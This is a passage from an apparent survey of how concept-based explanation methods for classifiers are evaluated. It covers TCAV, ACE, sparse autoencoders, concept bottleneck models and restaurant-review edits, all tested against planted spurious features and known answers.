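De Santis and colleagues could measure the importance of their tags because they had planted them and knew which examples to collect. In nearly all the tests so far, researchers likewise put the planted feature on a list of concepts, usually a short one, and check whether the method ranks it highly. Someone who inspects a real classifier has no list known to include the deciding feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A user who tested that network for medical concepts such as "fracture line" might get high scores for all of them and never think to test for the scanner.

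### A tag, a pair of stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues simulated this situation with X-rays of children's hands (five age groups), X-rays of knees (five grades of arthritis) and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They altered the training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands, by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. A network can then recognise that class from the added signal alone.

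To find out whether a network had learned to do so, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to some other class. They added the signal and counted how many images switched to class $j$, the one that had carried the signal in training:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x + s) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class of image $x$, and $s$ is the signal. They call a network "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and every class. A high score shows that the signal can override the rest of the image, but the network may still be using the bones.

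For the hands, the ordinary concepts were the parts a radiologist would inspect: three sets of finger joints, two forearm bones and the wrist. A radiologist annotated 325 images for each concept, and the researchers refitted each CAV 100 times. They compared the TCAV scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers.

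| Situation | Result for TCAV |
|---|---|
| Spurious network, signal on the list | Tag and stripes detected, blur not detected |
| Spurious network, signal not on the list | Scores not significantly different from a normal network's, for any signal |
| Normal network, signal on the list | No false alarm |

TCAV was better than saliency maps at avoiding false alarms. For the dogs, plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to a map of the tag alone when the network relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it didn't.

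TCAV did not reveal a signal that nobody had named. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation represents the wrist and another represents the tag. The gradient of the class score is $(3, 0)$ in a normal network and $(0.5, 5)$ in a spurious one. With a CAV of $(1, 0)$ for the wrist, the sensitivities are 3 and 0.5. Both are positive in every image, so the wrist has a TCAV score of 1 in both networks, although it matters far less in the second. A measure that included the size of the effect would show the drop, but a user with only the spurious network wouldn't know that 0.5 was unusually low.

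The statistical evidence for this result is weaker than the table suggests. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on pooled scores ignores which concept each score belongs to. If one network gives the wrist 0.9 and the ulna 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.9, the test treats the two sets of scores as identical. However, the comparison gave TCAV an advantage by supplying a normal network. In practice, users rarely have a healthy copy of the network they are worried about.

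Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for deployment. They told only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Influence functions, the last method in the table, list the training images that most affected a prediction.

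| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Spurious network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a saliency map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. The paper concludes that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know what to look for. That seems slightly too strong, since uninformed participants with TCAV or SmoothGrad rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. A drop from 4 to 3 might prompt a closer look, but it probably wouldn't stop the deployment. The medians are also noisy, since informed participants without explanations preferred the spurious network.

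### Widening the list

One reply is that TCAV was never meant to find unnamed features. It scores only the concepts the user supplies, so a missing concept is the user's omission. Adebayo and colleagues, who include Been Kim, one of TCAV's inventors, largely accept this. They advise users to decide beforehand which signal they suspect and test it against the class it may be tied to.

A hospital could also add tags, image borders, scanner types and blur to the list of concepts it tests, which would probably catch some common shortcuts. But each concept has to be tested against each class, so 200 concepts and five classes require 1,000 tests. At a threshold of $p < 0.01$, about ten of those would pass by chance even if the network used none of the concepts. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but makes weak shortcuts harder to detect. A longer list also doesn't help with the blur,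 which TCAV failed to detect even when tested for it directly.

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that the number of possible concepts may be unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones. They propose taking the concepts from the images instead.

### Cutting images into concepts

The ACE method clusters image segments and gives each cluster a TCAV score. It starts with about 50 images of one class and cuts each at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups segments with similar activations in a late layer. It then removes segments far from the centre of their cluster.

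ACE found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball to a standard image network's "basketball" class. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training images of basketball and found jerseys in 48. They also scattered patches of each class's four top concepts over blank images. For some classes, the network still classified most of these images correctly, and they give basketball jerseys as an example of a pattern that seems to be enough for the network to recognize the class. So ACE can find a feature that nobody had listed, and there is some evidence that the network relies on it.

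Nobody knows everything the network uses to recognise basketball, so this experiment can't show what ACE missed. The human tests can't show this either, because they measure plausibility, meaning whether the clusters look coherent to people. Thirty participants found the odd one out among six image segments 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled ones.

ACE's design makes some shortcuts hard to find. It discards segments that resemble few others, such as a patch of grass that appears in only one picture of a police van. This keeps stray segments out of the clusters, but it would also remove a shortcut that occurs in 2% of a class's images, because a sample of 50 would contain only about one example. A blur over the whole background is also hard to find, because it has no outline that ACE could use to separate it into a segment.

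Adebayo and colleagues tested ACE's segmentation step on their planted signals. It was ineffective for the stripes and the blur, and it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images. They take this as a sign that ACE may miss hidden signals. That seems right for the stripes and the blur, but less so for the tag. If all 50 images of a class carry the tag, 25% gives about 12 clean examples, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that TCAV works well with 10 to 20 examples per concept. Testing the segmentation step alone doesn't show whether those 12 tags would survive the clustering.

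### Fifteen shapes, of which five matter

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of TCAV and ACE. Ten concepts may all have high scores and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. They therefore measure how well the network can work from the concepts alone. A small additional network translates the concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from those. If $A_c$ is the best accuracy achieved in this way, $A_f$ the accuracy of the original network and $a_r$ the accuracy of guessing, the completeness of the set is

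$$\eta = \frac{A_c - a_r}{A_f - a_r}$$

If accuracy is 86% from the concepts, 90% from the original network and 50% from guessing, completeness $\eta$ is $0.36/0.40 = 0.9$. The method searches for directions that make $\eta$ high, and requires each direction to match a coherent set of image patches and to differ from the other directions.

A score called ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the $m$ concepts in the set $C$. It is a Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what a concept adds over all the orders in which one could add the concepts:

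$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

ConceptSHAP can capture concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose an image belongs to the class if it contains exactly one of two shapes. Knowing whether one of the shapes is present doesn't help predict the class, so each shape has a completeness of 0, while the pair has a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP gives each shape $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. TCAV could easily miss both, because adding either shape raises the class score in half of the images and lowers it in the other half. Each shape then gets a TCAV score of 0.5, the same as a concept with no effect.

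The test of the discovery method used images built from 15 kinds of shape in random colours. Each shape appeared with a probability of 0.5, and only five of them determined the labels. Each method had to return five concepts. For each method, eight people looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. An automatic score also measured how well the concept directions separated the true shapes.

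| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Automatic alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based method | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| k-means clustering | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| ACE, with its usual segments | 2.8 | not reported |

Five different shapes picked at random would include 1.7 relevant ones on average, so ACE did better than chance, but it still missed about two of the five and did worse than even plain clustering.

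The new method's perfect result needs some qualification. The researchers told it to look for five concepts, a number a user wouldn't know. Participants named the concepts by choosing from a list of the 15 shapes, so they didn't have to recognise anything unexpected. The method also searches for directions that predict the true labels, and only the five relevant shapes do, so a version that never saw the classifier might have found them too. Yeh and colleagues themselves note that completeness can describe a dataset without any model.

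A list of concepts can also have a completeness of 1 and still omit a hidden shortcut. Suppose a network uses both the bones and a hospital tag, and either one alone predicts the age group perfectly. Concepts for the bones alone would allow a correct prediction for every image, so their completeness would be 1. A user could conclude that the list is finished even though it omits the tag.

### Sparse autoencoders and planted directions

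Sparse autoencoders produce many more candidates, since they describe a layer with thousands of learned directions. The tests on artificial activations with known features involve no classifier, so they don't show whether a direction influences a decision. They do test whether an autoencoder can find a known direction, which it must do to reveal a shortcut that lies along it.

Korznikov and colleagues planted their 3,200 features as directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. For each true direction $f_i$, they looked for the closest learned direction $d_j$:

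$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

In the more realistic version, even TopK, the best type, recovered fewer than half of the features. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones, so a rare shortcut is likely to be missed. The autoencoders still explained 71% of the variance in the activations, which shows that good reconstruction doesn't mean the features have been found. In the simpler version, BatchTopK autoencoders explained 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

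They ran their partly random baselines on a language model's activations, not on the planted features, so there is no random baseline for these recovery figures. As a rough comparison, among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.35 and practically never reaches 0.8. Three matches are therefore more than chance would produce, but they are useless for finding a shortcut.

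Scores on the language model were close, but fully trained autoencoders still did significantly better than the partly random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on matching single directions to concepts, and in 20 of 30 on targeted edits. TopK's large advantage on planted features didn't carry over to the language model, because its partly random versions also came close to the fully trained one.

The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is larger, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 directions because they assume that real models also contain more features than an autoencoder can hold. The perfect autoencoder that Chanin built as a control also contains only 4,096 of the true directions, so a shortcut among the other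 12,288 features would have no direction of its own.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on this benchmark as well. The table gives the results with 100 active directions.

| Type | Variance explained | Average cosine with the closest match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Random directions would score roughly 0.13 to 0.15, so all four types learned something. The ranking is less certain, because Matryoshka came last here but recovered features best among the five types that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, which included JumpReLU and BatchTopK but not TopK. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. A real network has no planted features that would show a user which settings suit it.

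The newest and most negative result comes from *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, in which Plascencia (2026) trained autoencoders 200 times on artificial data to find out when features that occur together merge into one. No run merged features or recovered the full set. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the closest learned directions had median cosines of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, so they were about 45 to 60 degrees off. The recovery threshold of 0.95 was strict, and the runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings. Even so, a direction that is 45 degrees off mixes the feature with other things, and a user who looked at its top examples might well give it the wrong name.

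The only evidence for image networks is informal. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP by looking at the images that activated rare features. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

### What people notice for themselves

Even a perfect discovery method produces only candidates, and someone has to look at them and recognise what they have in common. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested with 1,150 participants whether explanations help people work out a network's rule. They used saliency maps and similar methods, not concept methods.

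Participants saw five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation for each. They then predicted the network's output for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this process for three rounds in total. One group never saw any explanations, and another saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network. If the explanations had been visible during the test, a map that merely encoded the predicted class would have produced perfect scores.

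The researchers used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The network had misclassified half of the examples they showed participants, so knowing the animals didn't help. For another network, they chose two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape, so participants would be less likely to find the rule on their own. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's output in the third round.

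| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Map that ignores the network | 61.4% | 80.2% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% |

Over all three rounds, participants predicted the network's output for the huskies and wolves significantly better with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a method that covers parts of the image than with no explanation. For the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave a significant improvement. Nobody had told the participants about the background, so the husky and wolf result is fairly good evidence that people can pick up an unnamed shortcut. But they never had to say what the network relied on.

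The leaf task was easier than intended. People who saw no explanations reached 78.6% after only 15 examples, and those who saw SmoothGrad explanations reached 86.3%, about eight percentage points more. Most of what participants learned therefore came from the images and the predictions. Without the group that saw no explanations, SmoothGrad would have looked much more successful.

The husky result is more encouraging than that of the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, partly because the tasks were different. Colin and colleagues deliberately showed many of the network's mistakes, and a husky on snow that the network calls a wolf is a strong clue that it relies on the snow. A hospital whose X-rays all come from the same place may have no comparable images, in which the tag and the bones point to different answers.

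Explanations also stopped helping when the relevant difference was subtle. On a third task, with two species of fox that a network often confused, participants did no better with any of the methods than without explanations. Colin and colleagues suspect that a map isn't enough in such cases because it shows where the important features are in the image but not what they are. A concept explanation should in principle identify them. However, Colin and colleagues also describe a study on synthetic images in which the researchers controlled the attributes that biased the classifier. People given concept-based or counterfactual explanations were no better at identifying those attributes than people given none.

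## What do harder datasets with known answers show?

When a single obvious feature decides the label, even a poor explanation method can find it. Researchers have therefore built datasets in which the deciding feature competes with easier ones, several parts of the input decide the label together, or the classifier relies on a feature more in some inputs than in others. They have also changed one property of a natural-looking text or picture and recorded how the classifier's output changes. They still need to know what the trained classifier relies on, which is harder to determine with more complicated data.

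### Why a network may ignore a subtle cue

Making a test harder by planting a subtler feature can fail before any explanation method is applied, because a network will usually predict the label from something easier if it can. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains this preference by treating learning as a way of compressing the labels.

Suppose you want to send someone the labels of $N$ images that they already have. You can send a rule for predicting the labels, plus whatever extra information they need to correct the rule's predictions. The total length of the message in bits is

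$$J(N) = L + N\ell$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule and $\ell$ is the average number of extra bits per image. A short, unreliable rule is cheapest for a few images, while a long, accurate one pays off for many. If rule 2 is longer but more accurate than rule 1, it becomes the cheaper choice when

$$N > \frac{L_2 - L_1}{\ell_1 - \ell_2}$$

The dataset consists of handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether a digit is at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always determines the label, while its colour, red or green, matches the label in 75% of images. A rule based on colour then needs about 0.81 extra bits per image, and a perfect rule based on shape needs none. If the colour rule took 50 bits to describe and the shape rule 2,000 (these two numbers are invented), the best compression would use colour for datasets smaller than $1950/0.81 \approx 2{,}400$ images and shape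 for larger ones.

To find out whether networks behave like this, Marty and colleagues trained small ones on datasets of different sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched from one feature to the other had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes, though the real switch was gradual and the predicted one abrupt. The researchers estimated the length of a rule from how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn it, so a "simple" rule is largely one that this network learns from few examples, and the theory isn't a fully independent explanation. The networks had only two hidden layers, and larger ones may switch at different points.

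A third feature lets the researchers adjust the difficulty. The last column of pixels in each image contains a watermark, a random pattern of 32 dots drawn from one of two banks with $K$ patterns each. Red means "at least 5" when the pattern comes from the first bank, and green does when it comes from the second. If both banks are equally common, neither the colour nor the watermark predicts the label on its own, but together they determine it exactly. The shape matches the label only 85% of the time in this version, because the researchers flipped 15% of the labels before assigning the colours.

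To use the watermark, a network has to memorise $2K$ patterns. The researchers varied $K$ from 1 to 100, and networks with more patterns to memorise needed more training images before they stopped using the shape. If a researcher plants a complicated watermark next to a fairly reliable shape and trains on too few images, the network won't use the watermark, so an explanation that leaves it out would be correct. To make the network use the watermark, the researcher can add training images, reduce the number of patterns or make the shape less reliable.

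Marty and colleagues didn't test any explanation methods, but their dataset would be well suited to testing them. A network trained on a small sample of the data can rely on different features than one trained on a large sample, so a researcher could use the two networks to expose a baseline that ignores the model.

How hard a cue is for a network to learn doesn't determine how hard it is for a person to find, so a test's designer has to set the two difficulties separately. For example, a watermark with two patterns per bank is easy for a network to memorise, but a person could miss it because it occupies only one column of pixels.

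### Birds with removable parts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds in which each class is a combination of parts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023, *FunnyBirds*) designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as classes.

No part has more than nine versions, so no single part can identify all 50 classes. But a network may not need all five parts. There are 54 possible combinations of tail and wings, so if the 50 classes are chosen at random, roughly 40% of the birds have a combination that no other class shares. A network could recognise those birds from their tail and wings alone, and for some birds several different pairs of parts would work.

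One of the dataset's scores allows for this. It uses a list of every set of parts that is enough to identify the class, and compares the explanation with the set it matches best. This is fairer than requiring all five parts, but the list comes from the data, not the network. If the tail and wings are enough, and so are the beak and feet, an explanation that names the beak and feet gets a full score even if the network uses the tail and wings.

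Hesse and colleagues also compare the explanation with the network's output. They remove each part in turn, measure how much the class score drops, and check whether the explanation ranks the parts in the same order as the drops. They acknowledge that this assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true.

They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, most of which produce saliency maps. All of them did poorly at ranking the parts, even though they tended to identify the important areas. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, had the best overall score. This may reflect the network more than the explanation, because a map of separate contributions suits a network that adds them up. The order of the methods also changed from one network to another.

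The method closest to a concept explanation was ProtoPNet, which justifies a classification by showing patches of training images, called prototypes, that resemble patches of the new image. Of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet highlighted, only 51% showed a part that also appeared in the matching prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% covered four or five parts. A user would often be comparing a beak with a wing, or a whole bird with the background. However, this result mostly concerns plausibility. The network may really match patches this way, which would make the explanation faithful but of little use to a person.

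### Robots and missing concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built two datasets for concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then compute the label from them. The first contains 7,680 different cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts with two main versions each, and a weighted combination of several parts determines how likely the robot is to be a Glorp. The researchers chose the weights so that no single part decides the type.

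They trained models with five lists of concepts, then measured accuracy before and after someone corrected the predicted concepts. The table shows the results for the standard concept bottleneck model when the corrections are always right. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| List of concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The seven concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
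| Concepts that people would list from the training data | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The second row shows how an incomplete list lowers accuracy. The true rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat. The feet come in ten shapes, but only six appear in the training images, and the list names only those six. In the test images, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes, so the model predicts "no" for every foot shape on the list. Even with every prediction about the listed concepts corrected, it classifies only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the true concepts, the figures are 91% and 93%.

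Three newer designs also pass other information from the image to the final stage, which could in principle have made up for the missing concept, but none of them beat the ordinary network. A classifier trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet could identify the foot shape from the internal values of one design, CEM, with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained only on the familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. CEM's internal values therefore contained the foot shape, but in a form that the rest of the model hadn't learned to use.

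In the last three rows, correct information makes the model worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each predicted probability with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so that 0.6 and 0.9 both became 1. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final stage must therefore have used information in the exact probabilities, an effect called leakage. For example, a value of 0.6 for "pointy feet" might carry information about the robot's hands. A user who reads the model's concepts and weights as its reasons would be misled, even though researchers often describe such models as interpretable by design. The same drop appeared on two real datasets, so the cartoon robots are probably not the cause.

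Because the researchers know the true weights, they can also recognise a mistake that an accuracy check would miss. The knees count against one of the two types, but they are so hard to see that the model detects them no better than chance. A user might reasonably forbid a negative weight on knees, and training then sets the weight to zero. The model becomes more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept now adds only one or two percentage points instead of about eight, because the model no longer uses the concept that most needed correcting.

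### Labels that depend on combinations

The second dataset consists of pictures of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once. With $c_j = 1$ if condition $j$ holds and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y = \prod_{j=1}^{27} c_j$$

A single violation makes the product zero, so small errors in the concepts add up quickly. If a model misjudges each condition independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one error on a board is $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^{27}$, which is 24% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 56% for $\varepsilon = 0.03$. When Skirzyński and colleagues shrank the pictures from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, each concept became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half.

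The models could leave uncertain boards to a human but had to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. The standard concept bottleneck model could decide 80% of the boards in the larger pictures and 59% in the smaller ones. An ordinary network could decide fewer than 5% at either size. Learning 27 conditions separately is evidently much easier than learning the whole rule from valid and invalid boards.

Yet even the bottleneck models hadn't quite learned the rule. When the researchers corrected all 27 concepts on the boards that the models had left to a human, three of the four designs still couldn't decide 38% to 49% of those boards. These were mostly invalid boards that broke only a few conditions. Under the true rule, a single violation makes a board invalid, so the models must have learned a softer version in which violations add up. An answer key that treated any one violation as enough to reject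 a board would therefore misdescribe these models, even though it would be correct for the dataset.

How researchers produce the invalid boards also matters. One method is to swap two digits within a column. The column still contains every digit, but both affected rows now have a duplicate. If all invalid boards came from such swaps, a network could classify every board correctly without checking the columns, so it wouldn't need to learn the full rule.

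*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a similar test for language models that make quick decisions. The test plants rules that require either any one of several trigger words or two together, and measures how often each model follows them. The four models with at least four billion parameters followed between 88.4% and 96.5% of the rules. A smaller model followed simple "or" rules but failed on rules that required two conditions at once. For that model, an explanation that names both conditions would match the planted rule but not the model's behaviour.

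The paper also gives a medical example of how redundant cues make such rules hard to explain. A patient is having continuous seizures and is in shock, and either is enough for the model to choose "immediate". Removing one word at a time made one of the emergencies look less important than it was, because the other kept the output high. Methods that remove groups of words identified both as important.

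### Textured clothes

In most of these tests, a feature either matters or doesn't. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether a method can measure how much a concept matters in each image. They criticized existing benchmarks as too artificial and far removed from how people use explanations, citing the backpack floating on a bamboo forest in Yang and Kim's dataset.

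The researchers built Textured Fashion MNIST from small pictures of clothes, replacing the surface of each garment with a texture from an image search. In the training set, T-shirts have spirals, other shirts have zigzags, and the remaining classes have dots or stripes. A network can therefore use the texture, the outline of the garment or both. To measure reliance on texture, the researchers take a T-shirt with spirals, blend the texture 10% of the way towards zigzags and record how much the trained network's prediction changes. This number is the known answer for that image.

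This dataset's advantage is that the known answer is a matter of degree. Its images aren't obviously more natural than a backpack in a forest, since they show people wearing spirals cut from image search results. The training images contain only unmixed textures, so a blended texture might make the network behave oddly. The researchers reduced this risk by training on blends of whole images, which encourages a network to change its output smoothly between them.

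They compared TCAV with a method of their own called Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). Instead of using the slope, as TCAV does, RCAV takes a real step of length $\alpha$ along the concept vector $v$ and measures the change in the class probability $h_k$:

$$s(x) = h_k\big(a(x) + \alpha v\big) - h_k\big(a(x)\big)$$

If the probability rises at first and then falls, the slope and the step can have opposite signs. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10 and tested how often each method correctly said which of two images was more sensitive to the concept; guessing would be right half the time. They ran the same test on microscope slides of lymph nodes, after increasing the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training images. For the slides, the known answer is how much the prediction changes when they alter the contrast by 3%, a difference people can hardly see.

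| Method | Textured Fashion MNIST | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 64% | 92% |
| TCAV | 53% | 45% |

On the slides, the rank correlation with the true effect (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV. Pfau and colleagues' conclusion that TCAV does no better than random at this task is too strong, because the result comes from an early layer. In three later layers, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of the pairs correctly, though RCAV was still clearly better at 83% to 91%.

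RCAV's 64% on the textures is a modest success, and the method worked in only two layers of the network. A user who doesn't know the true effects couldn't tell which two. The researchers traced the problem to the assumption that a concept has a single direction. They changed the texture of many garments and recorded how the activations moved. If texture had one direction, all the movements would be parallel. By their measure, the best single direction captured between 24% and 44% of the movement, depending on the layer. For contrast on the slides, it captured up to 84%. No single concept vector can fully solve this, because different garments need different vectors.

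They also tested for false positives on ordinary photographs, with colour as a concept for "apron" and texture as a concept for "great white shark". With TCAV, both concepts were significant in every layer. With RCAV, neither was significant in any layer after correcting for the number of tests. Most of the improvement came from a stricter significance test. RCAV shuffles the labels of the example images, fits a vector to each shuffled set, and counts how often those vectors score as high as the real one. Before the correction for the number of tests, the false positive rate for the shark using this test was 13% with RCAV and 60% with TCAV. Using a t-test, the rates were 93% and 100%.

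Nobody knows whether the network ignores texture in sharks, though. The researchers chose the pairs because a connection seemed unlikely, so they relied on a plausible guess rather than a known answer. The stricter test may also miss concepts that matter. Pfau and colleagues point out that if the network is linear after a given layer, every vector gets the highest possible score. The shuffled vectors then always score the same as the real one, so the test can't find any concept significant, even one that decides the class.

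### Rewritten restaurant reviews

People can make controlled edits to text without making it artificial. For *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues (2022) asked workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time: the food, the service, the noise or the ambience. A worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", or remove the lobster, and leave the rest alone. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text's aspects, and five rated it from one to five stars.

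The researchers trained language models to predict the star rating, mostly on original reviews or single edits so that the models couldn't learn from comparing two versions. If $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities that a model gives to the five ratings, the true effect of an edit is

$$f(x_{\text{edited}}) - f(x_{\text{original}})$$

Each explanation method has to predict this effect from the original review. Here too, the model's reliance on a concept is a matter of degree. For BERT, a widely used language model of the time, changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

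The baseline finds another unedited review that has the aspects the edited one should have. If the edit turns bad food into good food and leaves the service bad, it picks a review with good food and bad service. It then runs the model on that review and subtracts the model's output for the original. Unlike a model-blind baseline, it uses the classifier's outputs, but not its internals. The table shows the errors for BERT, where lower is better. For direction, 0 means the predicted effect points the same way as the true one, and random guesses score 1.

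| Method | How it estimates the effect | Overall error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Baseline | A similar review with the new aspect | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the model's output from all four aspects | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Average output with the new value minus the average with the old | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
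| INLP | Removes the aspect from the activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model without the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Slope along the concept vector | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley value of the concept | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

No method estimated the size of the effects as well as the baseline. INLP matched it on direction, and S-Learner had a lower overall error. The other four did worse than the baseline on every measure, although CONEXP and TCAV came within 0.01 of its overall error. TCAV predicted the direction no better than chance. S-Learner's advantage over CONEXP probably comes from accounting for the other aspects. Restaurants with good food may also have good service, and CONEXP's estimate for food then includes some of the effect of service.

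The comparison is much less fair to TCAV than it appears from the table. Abraham and colleagues fitted its concept vector to separate reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't, so the vector doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. TCAV also receives no information about the direction of the edit. For a review that doesn't mention the food, it has to give the same answer whether the worker adds praise or criticism, although the two have opposite effects. The baseline and S-Learner receive the direction and an estimate of all four aspects. A better test would fit a vector that separates good food from bad food and set its sign by the direction of the edit.

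Although the bar is low, the results are still informative about the methods that had the relevant information. CONEXP was given the direction of every edit and still did worse than using a single similar review. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect, so they were also tested on edits they weren't designed to handle.

A baseline that ignores BERT and reports only the average effects in the human ratings might also have done well. Changing the food from negative to positive adds 1.84 stars in the human ratings and 1.90 in BERT's, and the figures for noise are 0.72 and 0.75. For service, the human effect is 0.98 and BERT's is 1.42, so the baseline would be noticeably wrong. That makes service the most useful of the three for testing whether a method has learned something about BERT.

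### Birds with the wrong attributes

Image generators now allow similar edits to pictures. *SUB* (2025) uses one to test whether concept bottleneck models detect concepts in the image itself. These models often learn from CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. Because birds of one species look much alike, a model could recognise the species and then report its usual attributes, such as a red breast for every robin, even one with a blue breast.

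SUB contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds, each with one attribute of colour, shape or pattern that differs from what is normal for the species. There are 50 pictures for each of 768 combinations of species and new attribute. If a model predicts the usual attribute instead of the one in the picture, its concept prediction isn't faithful to the image. The test is demanding because the species is a strong cue for the wrong answer.

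SUB tests only the first stage of the model, which predicts the attributes, while the robots test the final stage, which uses them. A model could predict every attribute correctly and still have a final stage that uses them in ways its user doesn't expect, as the leakage in the robot models shows.

### What realism costs

The researchers know every part of the cartoon robots and can change one without changing anything else. For reviews, they rely on a worker to edit the text so that only one aspect changes. One edit in CEBaB turns "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" into "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The dataset labels this as a change in ambience from negative to unknown, though most readers would say that the overall opinion changed. The rating rises from one star to five, and in the answer key the whole increase counts as an effect of ambience.

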